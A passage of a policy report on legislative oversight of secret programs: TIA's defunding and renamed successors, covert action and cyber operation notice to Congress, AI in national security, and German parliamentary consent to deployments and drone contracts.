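Much of the surviving work went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small research office at NSA headquarters that served all the intelligence agencies. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some of the link discovery projects had survived. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) gave the new names of two components.

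Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build the TIA prototype. After the ban, executive Brian Sharkey wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would now be called Basketball. Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. Genoa II, the project for teams of analysts, became Topsail. Government Executive then reported that the test network had also moved, under a new name.

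The evidence for these and related claims varies in quality.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype became Basketball under ARDA | Company e-mails, and a Pentagon document showing funding until September 2004 and describing the system in the original contract's words | Documented, with unnamed sources naming ARDA as sponsor |
| Genoa II became Topsail | A $3.7 million award in October 2005 with a nearly identical description | Strong, though the change of name rests on unnamed sources |
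| The test network continued, with at least 15 NSA connections by December 2004 | Official documents, and a Defense Intelligence Agency official speaking on the record about the network | Documented |
| The NSA tried TIA tools on its own data, and they crashed | Two unnamed former officials | Reported |
| The NSA used TIA tools to monitor people in the United States | Former officials who thought it plausible | Inferred |

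The last claim, that the NSA used the tools in its domestic program, matters most for privacy and has the least support. National Journal said its documents did not show this. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told Government Executive that the tools were of a kind the NSA could have used in that program, but that he did not know whether it had.

Congress had probably approved Basketball and Topsail, since both fit the exempted category of analysis and collaboration tools, though nobody without access to the classified annex can confirm this. Harris (2006), in *Controversial counter-terror program lives on*, wrote that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only", which suggests, without enough evidence, that an agency defied the law.

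Even Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and had led the campaign against TIA, was unsure whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. When he asked at a committee hearing in February 2006, the director of national intelligence and the FBI director said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, offered to answer in closed session.

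### Why software is hard to defund

Several agencies usually pay for similar software at once. In September 2002, a year before the ban, ARDA awarded $64 million for its own research on analyzing massive amounts of data. At least six of its contractors also worked for Poindexter. Congress left ARDA's program alone, and because the program predated the ban, it was hard to call a successor to TIA. GAO counted nearly 200 data-mining projects across the government in 2004, as Carlson (2004) reported in *GAO Report Reveals Rampant Federal Data Mining*.

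Renaming the work did not change its legal position, since the ban covered successors, but made it harder for outsiders to recognize. The security expert Bruce Schneier, writing about Tangram, a later intelligence project for scoring suspects, concluded that a program Congress defunds "just comes back under a different name" (Schneier, 2006, *Total Information Awareness Is Back*). This describes Basketball well, but it is too sweeping because much of TIA did not come back.

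A funding ban also does not delete copies of software that agencies already have. DARPA planned to leave working prototypes, with source code, at the intelligence agencies. According to Government Executive's sources, the NSA seems to have taken some tools and tested them without telling Poindexter's staff. An analyst who runs such a copy on an office computer uses a salary and a machine that Congress has already paid for, so it would be difficult to show that anyone had committed money to the forbidden program.

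The sums are also small. Congress discovered the bombing of Cambodia when the Pentagon needed permission to move about $500 million, and the Topsail award was less than one percent of that.

A funding ban is much more effective before software works than afterwards, because developing it requires paid researchers. The president of Cycorp, one of Poindexter's contractors, told the Associated Press that the ban had left a seven-figure gap in the company's budget. By early 2006 the Air Force laboratory that managed Topsail's contracts was canceling the project for lack of funds.

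### What the cut-off achieved

The ban ended Poindexter's office and most of its work. The administration had asked for $169.2 million for the office's programs in fiscal 2004. The Pentagon inspector general's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) confirmed that Congress had eliminated funding for most of TIA's components. No published evidence shows that the surviving projects searched Americans' credit card or medical records in the way Poindexter had proposed. Secrecy makes this less reassuring than it would be for an open program, but the ban at least made such use unlawful for the tools it covered.

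Wyden's amendment also gave Congress a public list of projects, budgets and deployment dates that would not otherwise have existed. The inspector general's audit, which three senators had requested, found no privacy violations. But it faulted DARPA for building a system with likely uses in law enforcement without first assessing its effect on privacy, although no rule required an assessment.

Poindexter told CSO (2004), a magazine for security managers, that TIA had ended in name only. He had an obvious interest in saying so and had left the government before the ban passed.

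The cut-off also did some harm by leaving the surviving tools with weaker safeguards, when critics of TIA had wanted stronger ones. DARPA had planned to spend about $4 million in 2004 on Genisys Privacy Protection, a project to control access to personal data and record misuse. *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns* (Sniffen, 2004) reports that the government ended the two most advanced privacy projects while data-mining research went on. ARDA also dropped the work on audit trails.

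The shutdown of TIA also set a bad example by giving officials good reason to keep similar programs secret. Poindexter had first planned to classify TIA, but the Pentagon made it public, partly to attract new ideas. While Congress was shutting it down, the NSA was secretly collecting large amounts of phone and internet data under a presidential order that Congress had never voted on.

### A similar ban on AI

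In 2003 TIA needed separate research projects to translate text, extract names from it and find links between people. A general-purpose AI model can now do all three, and an agency may already have bought one for office work. A ban like section 8131 would now be much harder to write, because there might be no program to name. Asking an existing model to search for suspicious patterns would not make it a "successor" to or "component" of any program.

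Congress could instead ban the activity, for example by refusing to fund searches of the financial or medical records of people who are not under suspicion, whatever software the searches use. Both 2003 laws limited use, but only for TIA and programs derived from it. Access to data is also easier to control than software, because banks, airlines and hospitals hold many of the records. An agency has to buy, request or demand them, which leaves evidence outside the agency. This control weakens once the government has its own copy.

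An exception for foreign intelligence would still be necessary, but its limits would be harder to enforce than in 2003, because the same model could search foreign intercepts and Americans' records on the same day without a new contract or installation. Only a record of what analysts asked and which data the model read would show how it had been used. Congress could make keeping such records a condition of the exception, which it did not do in 2003. Members of the intelligence committees would be the lawmakers best placed to check the records for classified systems.

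## Notice to Congress of covert action and cyber operations

The intelligence committees already receive reports of some secret operations. A covert action is an operation meant to influence events in another country while hiding the American role. Covert actions and cyber operations often need few people and little money, so the rules on combat troops and spending seldom give Congress a say in them. Congress instead relies on notice, which means officials must tell certain members about an operation but do not need their consent.

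### The presidential finding

In 1974, after newspapers revealed secret CIA operations abroad, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than to gather intelligence, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion".

That phrase allowed late notice. In 1980 President Carter told neither intelligence committee in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took this as a sign of distrust. He suggested that presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

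Congress adopted the idea in a law passed later that year. The law required advance notice to the intelligence committees but let a president limit notice of especially sensitive operations to eight people, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Senator Howard Baker secured a clause making clear that Congress had no power to approve or reject a covert action.

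The 1991 law that tightened the rules on findings after Iran-Contra also repealed Hughes-Ryan and gave covert action its first statutory definition, as Conner notes in *Intelligence Oversight*. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) sets out the current procedure:

1. The president determines that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.
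2. He signs a finding that names every agency with a significant part in the action. In an emergency, the written version may follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, or anything that breaks American law.
3. He reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" he may tell only the eight leaders, with written reasons.
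4. After 180 days he must open the finding to all members of the committees or explain why he still cannot.
5. He reports significant changes, such as a new risk to life or a large new expense.

The 180-day rule dates from 2010. The House Intelligence Committee had wanted the committees, rather than the president, to decide who would be told. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and the House accepted a milder Senate version.

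The law also recognizes that a president may claim constitutional authority to give no advance notice. The president must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion", so the loose 1974 deadline still applies to the operations that presidents most want to hide.

### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

In early January 1984, the CIA began mining Nicaragua's harbors as part of its support for the Contras. In late January, the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff director asked the agency for a briefing. The New York Times (1984) reported that the CIA sought two delays and did not brief the committee until March 8. The committee's leaders, the Republican Barry Goldwater and the Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan, said that CIA Director William Casey did not fully disclose the American role even then. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified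 records, the president's finding had indicated that no Americans would take part, but CIA officers led the attacks.

In early April the Senate debated new money for the Contras. When a colleague said that Reagan had approved the mining, Goldwater, who supported the program, strongly denied it. The next day he learned that Reagan had approved it in writing in February. Goldwater (1984, *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter*) wrote to Casey, "Bill, this is no way to run a railroad," and called the mining an act of war.

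The mines had reportedly damaged eight ships from five nations, according to The Washington Post. According to a news report of the time, *U.S. ‘right’ to mine ports*, the Senate voted 84 to 12 against using American funds for the mining and a House committee approved a similar resolution 23 to 1, but neither was binding. Casey later said he had been wrong not to tell the senators more clearly, according to *Casey/Nicaragua* (1984), from the television program Agronsky & Company.

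On June 6, with Reagan's approval, Casey signed an agreement with the committee. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) describes the agreement's purpose as ensuring prior notice of covert operations, including new ones within programs the committee already knew about. This closed an important gap, because a finding can cover years of activity and an agency can greatly expand a program without a new finding. The agreement still depended on good faith, and the White House soon hid its arms sales to Iran from the committees.

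The case also shows that an operation can go ahead even when Congress has notice of it. In his letter, Goldwater complained that his counterpart in the House had known about the mining. The House had already voted twice within a year to cut off aid to the Contras, so its members were willing to object, yet the mining went ahead. Congress took binding action only in October, when it banned the funding after months of public argument.

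The Senate committee had more success in 1983, before the mining. It refused to approve more funds for the Nicaragua program until the administration explained its aims in a new finding. Casey brought a draft in August, senators told him it was too broad, and he returned in September with a revised version that largely met their concerns. The senators had learned of the plan early enough to change it, and the administration needed their support to get the money.

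### How Congress moved cyber operations out of the covert action system

The legal definition of covert action excludes intelligence gathering, traditional law enforcement and "traditional" military activities. For years government lawyers disagreed about whether the military exception covered secret military hacking in peacetime. If it did not, the president had to sign a finding. The lawmakers who negotiated the defense policy law for 2019 complained that this uncertainty had confined the Pentagon to operations it could conduct openly, and that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations".

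A law that Trump signed in August 2018 provides that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity". It covers operations "short of hostilities", including those in peacetime. The Pentagon needs no presidential finding for these operations, and it reports them to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees instead of the intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service has asked whether the intelligence committees still learn enough about them.

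On its own initiative, Congress therefore gave up an existing check. Its reasons were reasonable, since the military already conducted secret operations on land, at sea and in the air without findings. But unlike a finding, the replacement rules do not make the president personally responsible for an operation.

One of those rules predates the 2018 law. Since December 2017, the defense secretary has had to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, an operation counts as sensitive if it meets three conditions:

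- The armed forces carry it out.
- Its target is a foreign terrorist group or a country with which American forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities.
- Officials rate at least one of several risks as medium or high, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, or the secretary decides to include it anyway.

A president who denies that a conflict amounts to hostilities, as Trump did in his May 1 letter on Iran, avoids the sixty-day limit, but the second condition then makes risky cyberattacks on that country subject to the 48-hour rule.

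The third condition is weaker because the executive rates the risks itself. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali 2019) also argues that the rule does not reach operations that prepare a foreign network for a later attack. These operations may matter more than the attack, since hidden access to a power company's network can alarm that country's government as much as a blackout. The Pentagon should still cover them in its quarterly briefings to the defense committees, but by then an operation may be three months old.

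### Seventeen months to see a memorandum

Trump also changed who approves cyber operations. Under Obama, offensive and defensive operations outside American networks needed the president's approval. In 2018 Trump replaced that process with a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The Pentagon's general counsel later said the order let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

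The Obama administration had shown Congress its rules, but the Trump administration resisted. In February 2019, senior members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked the president in a letter for the memorandum. By July one of them, the Republican Mac Thornberry, said the White House counsel had agreed to follow the earlier practice, but Congress still did not receive the document. Congress then used the defense policy law that Trump signed in December 2019 to require the administration to provide it within 30 days.

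Committee members first read the memorandum in March 2020, more than a month after that deadline. "It took over 17 months," the Democrat Jim Langevin complained in C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020), but he also said that reading it had made him more confident that the necessary checks were in place. So the White House seems to have gained little by withholding the memorandum, at least from the lawmakers most likely to object.

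The 48-hour rule was in force throughout. Congress could learn that an operation had taken place without being able to judge whether the official who ordered it had followed the president's rules.

Delegation has supporters in both parties. When Joe Biden's administration considered changing the memorandum, Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, urged the president to keep it as a deterrent, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*.

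A newer order moves some hacking outside the military. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of August 12, creates a program in which vetted American companies may break into, disrupt or destroy the computers of foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The officials may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

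These are real limits, but they all operate inside the executive branch. The annual report on the program goes to two White House advisers, and the memorandum does not provide for one to Congress. The 48-hour rule covers only the armed forces. The administration could also argue that the operations are traditional law enforcement and so need no finding, though that would be an odd description of hacking by contractors abroad. The memorandum also makes mistakes about targets more likely, because officials must presume that a group is independent of any foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

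| Operation | Who approves it | Who in Congress must be told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, including by computer | The president, in a signed finding | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Normally before it starts |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | The president, or the defense secretary under delegated authority | The defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward |
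| Other offensive military cyber operation | The same | The defense committees | At the next quarterly briefing |
| Company operation against foreign criminals | A Justice or Homeland Security official | Nobody, under the memorandum | No deadline |

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a further obstacle in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its users cannot fully explain, and the outer box is the official secrecy around it. Congress has long struggled with secrecy, but officials who briefed members could usually explain why they had acted, which they may not be able to do when they relied on AI.

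*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, gives examples of what lawmakers might miss. They might not know why an AI weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report. They might not even know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers may also be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a system. Deeks adds that Congress may not want to scrutinize AI closely, because both parties see it as essential to competing with China.

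Most of her remedies extend the notice rules. She proposes a framework law for high-risk national security AI, with reports modeled on those for covert action and risky cyber operations, and a notice requirement for certain AI decisions, modeled on the War Powers Resolution. She would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI, and set up an independent expert board inside the executive branch with access to classified systems. In a March 2026 lecture, she suggested a law requiring the president to approve high-risk uses, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026).

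Patel supports reporting but doubts that these notice models fit battlefield AI. They are designed for separate actions that someone can list, such as a raid or a hack, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce a stream of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which recommendations deserve notice, and members may lack the expertise to evaluate what they receive.

This objection is strong against notice of individual decisions but weaker against a finding for the whole system, since findings have always been able to cover programs that last for years. A president could approve a named system for a stated use. Following the model of the 1984 agreement, officials could notify the committees again when they gave the system a new kind of target or let it act without a person's approval. A signed finding would identify the person who chose to rely on the AI, though it would not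 explain how the AI reached its conclusions.

### A counterattack in three minutes

Rozenshtein's lecture on presidential power describes a hypothetical cyberattack that tests the 48-hour rule. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the East Coast power grid. Thirty milliseconds later, an AI system at Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, detects the intrusion. It calculates a 99.7 percent probability that the probe is preparation for an attack, and in less than a second it selects a counterattack under authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes, the system has shut down the foreign military's air defenses, disrupted its communications and destabilized its power grids.

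An officer hears about the operation at 3:51 and the president at 7:30. Rozenshtein has congressional leaders find out later that day, from CNN.

Such an operation would almost certainly count as sensitive, so the defense secretary would have to notify the committees in writing by about 3:50 a.m. two days later. Members could then compare an official account with the news, ask who had delegated the authority, demand the system's records, and restrict or defund similar operations. The notice would be valuable, particularly if the administration had at first denied responsibility.

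The notice would come too late for Congress to stop the attack. The other country might retaliate within hours, and Congress would then be debating a war that had already begun. The notice might also contain little explanation, because the people writing it would have learned of the operation only after it was over.

In this scenario, officials made the important human decision long before 3:47, by setting the rules for what the system could do by itself. Congress needs to see those rules before anyone uses them. The cyber notice law already requires the Pentagon to tell the committees 14 days before it changes its procedures for giving notice, and Congress could apply the same requirement to changes in delegated authority. It has begun to require notice of some decisions made before weapons are used, such as waivers of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

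Deeks accepts that the United States and its allies will need to respond to cyberattacks faster than people can. This need for speed is a good argument for letting software block an intrusion, but a much weaker one for letting it attack another country's power grid. In Rozenshtein's example, the system rejects blocking because it would work only temporarily, but even a temporary block might have given the president time to wake up and decide.

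### What informed members can do

Supporters of notice to eight congressional leaders argue that it protects sensitive operations while still involving Congress. A president can brief eight people in an afternoon, while a vote could take weeks and expose the plan. The leaders can object privately, and the president may think carefully before going ahead over their opposition. An official who must describe an operation to skeptical outsiders may also drop a foolish idea before proposing it. This deterrent effect is plausible but almost impossible to measure, since the operations it prevents leave no public trace.

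Critics reply that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they hear with other committee members. Members who object but cannot say so publicly have few ways to build a majority. If an operation goes wrong, the president can point out that congressional leaders knew. During the dispute over the mining, a Democrat on the Senate committee complained that "normal debate was short-circuited" because the operation was covert, according to the news story *Latin Debate Refocused*.

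The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the Gang of Eight to decide when to inform the rest of the committees. The committees' rules do not appear to contain a procedure for that, and members have said that the executive insisted on whatever procedures exist. Congress could fix this without the president's signature by changing its own rules.

Members of the full committees have better tools, since they can cut the CIA's budget, and the Senate committee can bargain over nominations to the agency's top jobs. Just Security notes that the committees have used their control of the budget to shape or end covert actions, but quotes the scholar Loch Johnson's view that "cheerleaders" for the agencies have outnumbered champions of accountability.

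The budget gives the committees leverage only when the agency needs them to approve more money. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve, which it can spend without asking Congress again, and each year it seeks funds to refill the reserve. The Contra war was so expensive that the administration soon had to return to the committees for more. If AI agents could run an influence campaign or break into foreign networks for a small fraction of the cost, the reserve might last for years, and the members who knew about the operation would have no funding request to refuse.

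## Parliamentary consent in Germany

The German government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, to send armed forces into a conflict abroad, so lawmakers can stop an operation before it starts. The Bundestag's budget committee must also approve any defense contract worth more than €25 million before the government signs it. By contrast, the U.S. Congress usually receives only notice of covert action.

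### The 1994 ruling

In 1993 the German government approved missions in Bosnia and Somalia for the Bundeswehr, the country's armed forces. The Free Democrats (FDP) and later the Social Democrats (SPD) filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. The court allowed such missions within a system of collective security, such as the United Nations or NATO, but held that the government must obtain the Bundestag's approval for any deployment of armed forces, in principle beforehand. *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the main holdings in English.

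The judges inferred this rule from the articles on the military in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and from a constitutional tradition that they traced back to 1918. They described the Bundeswehr as a "parliamentary army". No article states the rule itself. Wagner (2017) notes in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* that many constitutional lawyers found the historical claim bold. Groß adds in *25 Jahre wehrverfassungsrechtlicher Parlamentsvorbehalt* that the court later dropped the historical argument. By 2009 it argued instead that the use of force is too essential a decision to leave to the executive. Groß concludes that the Bundestag cannot narrow the rule by passing an ordinary law, because the rule has constitutional rank.

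Lawmakers first voted to send soldiers on an armed mission abroad, to Bosnia, on June 30, 1995. According to a Bundestag history of the case law, they also voted on the Kosovo war and on Afghanistan before any statute set out a procedure.

### What the 2005 Act requires

The Parliamentary Participation Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), applies when Bundeswehr soldiers are involved in armed operations outside Germany, or when the government should expect them to be. Planning does not count, and neither does humanitarian aid by soldiers who carry weapons only to defend themselves. The government must send its request in good time before the mission begins, and the request must state:

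- the mission's task, area and legal basis;
- the maximum number of soldiers and the capabilities of the force;
- the planned length;
- the expected cost and how the government will pay for it.

The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but may not amend it.

The Act offers a simplified procedure for minor missions, which must involve few soldiers and must not amount to taking part in a war. The government explains why the mission is minor, and the request goes to all members. Consent is then automatic unless a party group or five percent of the members demand a debate within seven days.

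The government may start a mission before the Bundestag approves it in an emergency, or to rescue people whom a public debate would endanger. It must still inform the Bundestag before and during the mission and ask for approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the mission must end. The Bundestag also has a right of recall, which lets it revoke its consent to any mission later.

The Bundestag has been stricter in practice than the Act requires. The Act sets no time limit on consent, but members normally give it for only 12 to 14 months. According to Wagner, they voted at least 18 times on the NATO-led force in Afghanistan and used the simplified procedure for only four renewals, in 2005 and 2006. Small missions also go to a vote. In 2026 the government asked to keep up to 50 soldiers in Bosnia, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Fortführung des Bosnien-Einsatzes der Bundeswehr*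 (2026). It also sought a new mandate for a European naval operation because the United Nations resolution behind it was expiring, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will IRINI-Mandat anpassen* (2026).

Parliament has weaker control over special forces operations. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes* (Bald, Barandat, Brzoska and colleagues, 2014), by a commission of researchers at a Hamburg peace institute, describes how the defense ministry briefed only 14 members of parliament on these operations. Those members could not tell their own party groups, a problem much like that of the Gang of Eight in Washington.

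### The radar planes over Turkey

In February 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, NATO sent AWACS radar planes to watch Turkey's airspace. Germans made up about a third of the crews. The German government called the flights routine and did not ask the Bundestag for a mandate, and a motion urging it to ask failed by 274 votes to 303. The FDP, then in opposition, went to court.

It won five years later. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) explains that the planes carried no weapons but could guide fighter aircraft and missile batteries to their targets. Soldiers who supply information that directly steers an attack, or who may order others to fire, are involved in an armed operation even if unarmed. Parliament must vote if there is concrete evidence that soldiers will soon be involved in fighting, but not if combat is merely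 possible.

The court also held that judges must read the rule in parliament's favor in doubtful cases and are not bound by the government's own assessment of the danger. In the United States, by contrast, presidents' lawyers have largely decided for themselves what "hostilities" means.

The judgment also explains why parliament has to vote before troops are deployed. By March 20, 2003, NATO had authorized its forces to attack hostile aircraft over Turkey. German involvement in combat then depended only on whether Iraq attacked. A German general testified that withdrawing the German crews would have forced NATO to end the whole operation. Parliament's right to recall the troops would have been almost useless in that situation.

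The FDP's victory came too late to affect the flights, which had ended in April 2003, and the judges had refused to issue a temporary order. But a party outvoted in parliament could still get a ruling on the law, which opponents of American wars have rarely managed.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks

The Hamburg commission warned in 2014 that armed drones flown from German soil, and "cyberwar", could open gaps in the Act, which concerns deployments outside Germany. A drone pilot at a German base never leaves the country. The 2008 judgment offers a good answer for the pilot, because it treats a soldier who directs fire as involved and gives little weight to where in the system the command is located. The judges also said that the Act cannot bindingly define what the constitution means by a deployment.

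Autonomous weapons are a harder case because whether the Bundestag must consent to their use depends on why its consent is required at all. According to Groß, some scholars point to the risk of a counterattack on Germany, others to the danger for German soldiers, and others to the legal duties that individual soldiers now bear under international criminal law. An autonomous aircraft launched from a safe distance could provoke a counterattack as easily as a piloted one, but it puts hardly any soldiers in danger.

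The court has relied on both kinds of risk. In 2008 it mentioned the danger to soldiers' lives and the chance that a small action could grow into a major war. In 2009 it included harm to other people affected by military action. German law therefore leaves much less room for the claim, made about the American boat strikes, that a war powers law protects only service members at risk. Still, the 2008 case involved crews in planes, and the Act's definition requires soldiers.

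If the court extended its reasoning to autonomous weapons, the Bundestag would have to vote before anyone switched on a system with permission to fire by itself. Such a system resembles the planes over Turkey, because after activation, whether there is combat depends only on the enemy's behavior.

In 2017, the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, expected military hacking to be an implicit part of a mission that the Bundestag had already approved, since the military's cyber command saw it only as a supporting tool. The service could hardly imagine a case in which hacking alone would make sense. That view looks dated now that American law explicitly provides for secret military hacking short of hostilities. It is also unclear whether hacking a foreign network from an office in Germany would be an "armed" operation.

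| Operation | Must the Bundestag agree first? |
|---|---|
| Soldiers fight abroad | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Unarmed soldiers guide weapons in an imminent conflict | Yes, since the 2008 judgment at the latest |
| A soldier in Germany fires from a drone abroad | Probably |
| Soldiers launch an autonomous aircraft into a conflict abroad | Probably, if the risk of escalation is enough |
| Soldiers hack an enemy during an approved mission | The mission's mandate would normally cover it |
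| Soldiers hack a foreign network outside any mission | Unclear |
| An intelligence agency hacks or launches a drone | Not under the Act, which covers only the Bundeswehr |

### Contracts above €25 million

The budget committee must approve each defense contract above €25 million before the government signs it, whether or not soldiers are deployed. The finance ministry submits a paper on each contract for the committee's review. On November 4, 2026, the committee had seven of these papers on its agenda, according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026). It approved six and released almost €1.5 billion, as hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reported. The seventh may have been postponed.

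Opposition members take part in the work. For one item in early 2026, a Bundestag committee agenda assigned the papers to members of five parties, including the far-right AfD, the Greens and the Left. But the papers on that agenda were marked restricted, so outsiders could not check what the ministry had told the committee.

### From unarmed to armed drones

The review can delay a weapon, as it did with armed drones. In 2017 the SPD, then the junior partner in the governing coalition, blocked a plan to lease Israeli Heron TP drones that could carry missiles. The next coalition agreed to lease them without weapons and to have the Bundestag decide separately on arming them after a legal and ethical debate. In December 2020 SPD leaders said the debate had not gone far enough. The same month the Greens, then in opposition, filed a motion against buying armed drones.

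A statement to the Bundestag from the Max-Planck-Institut concluded that neither international law nor the constitution bans armed drones in general or obliges Germany to buy them. Some supporters had argued that Germany was obliged to buy them because the state must protect its soldiers.

After the 2021 election, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP formed a government and agreed to allow armed drones under binding and transparent conditions. The drones were to protect soldiers on missions abroad, and the coalition rejected extrajudicial killings. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee released about €150 million for missiles. The debate had produced some rules, but the Bundeswehr had waited about five years for them. It is unclear how much of the change of mind came from the arguments rather than from the war and the new coalition.

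### Buying loitering munitions in installments

Loitering munitions, also called kamikaze drones, circle over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. On February 25, 2026, the budget committee approved seven-year framework contracts for these weapons with two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. The first orders were worth about €269 million each, according to DroneXL (2026), and will equip a German brigade in Lithuania. The news agency dpa reported in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) that the ministry plans to buy tens of thousands of them.

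The committee cut the government's planned funding from around €4.4 billion to €2 billion, or €1 billion for each company, as Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army* reported. Orders beyond the cap need new approval, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The ministry must report on its purchases before it can get that approval. The newsletter Grosswald, in *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, calls the arrangement "control-by-instalment" and reports that the Greens raised concerns about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Later in the year the ministry asked the committee to approve a further purchase, from Rheinmetall, Tassev wrote in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*.

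A spending cap suits these weapons because each one can be used only once. The Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 percent of them to hit their targets in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). At that rate it would need up to four for each hit, so with heavy use the ministry would soon have to return to the committee.

The cap is much less useful for controlling what the weapons can do by themselves. The conditions described in press reports cover spending and reporting, not autonomy. A software update that let a munition choose its own targets might cost far less than €25 million, and the committee would then have no separate contract to approve. The committee could address this by approving the next installment only if the ministry discloses such changes.

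### One request in 188

From the 1994 ruling to July 2018, the government sent the Bundestag 188 requests for missions abroad, and members approved 187, according to the Bundestag's *Thema Bundeswehreinsatz im Ausland im BT* (2018). The remaining request went to committees and never reached a final decision. About 138 of the approvals were renewals. On average, about 13 percent of members voted no.

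The need for parliamentary consent can constrain the government even when no request is refused. Wagner gives two explanations for the lack of refusals, and both are probably true. In a parliamentary system the majority in the chamber keeps the government in office, so its members are unlikely to vote against their own ministers. Governments also want broad support for sending troops, and may drop or change a plan before filing a request. This second effect is difficult to measure because the concessions happen in private. Critics have suspected, for example, that the government never asked to extend its Afghan mission to the south because it feared losing the vote. In 2006 domestic constraints kept the German battle group, a rapid-reaction force, out of Congo.

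The purchase decisions are better evidence of parliament's influence. The cut from €4.4 billion to €2 billion is on record, and the governing parties have a majority on the committee that made it. Members of a governing party may find it easier to cut a minister's contract than to refuse a mission, because a smaller order does not embarrass the government in front of its allies.

The main argument against the rule also concerns allies. Christian Democrats have long said that it makes Germany a less reliable partner, particularly in joint units that cannot work without German crews. A reform commission's ideas led to a 2016 bill listing activities that normally need no vote, but the bill lapsed. Sauer (2024), in *Die Rolle des Parlaments in zukünftigen vernetzten Engagements und Einsätzen der Bundeswehr*, replies that the Bundestag can approve a mission quickly, and that he knows of no mission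 that had to go ahead without Germany because of the rule. His reply is a fair answer on delay, but it is less relevant to missions that the government chose not to propose.

Pressure from allies also limits the Bundestag's choice in practice. Deployment still requires a vote if NATO invokes its mutual defense clause, but according to the research service's *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), refusing would probably conflict with Germany's treaty obligations. If Germany itself is under attack, a parliamentary declaration of a state of defense already authorizes the use of the armed forces, so no separate vote is needed.

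Members can vote regularly on a mission without understanding it. Sauer cites a parliamentary inquiry into Afghanistan, which found that the Bundestag had renewed the mission without enough information or a proper evaluation. He proposes that the government submit an evaluation report with each renewal request. Members would need these reports even more for a mission that relied on AI, since they could learn little from a troop ceiling about what the software does.

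### What depends on a parliamentary system

Congress would probably not match the Bundestag's near-perfect approval rate. A chancellor can combine a vote on a mission with a vote of confidence in the government, as Gerhard Schröder did in 2001 to hold his coalition together over Afghanistan. Only four Greens voted against him, while the Christian Democrats, who supported the mission, voted no because they opposed his government. A US president cannot do this and often faces a Congress controlled by the other party. Requiring prior consent in the United States would therefore lead to more refusals, but also to more deadlock when force was justified.

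The quiet bargaining would also change under a presidential system. A German government listens to its backbenchers because it needs their support to stay in office, whereas a president stays in office after losing a vote. A president would have a reason to bargain only if he needed the vote to act, and American presidents have often acted without one.

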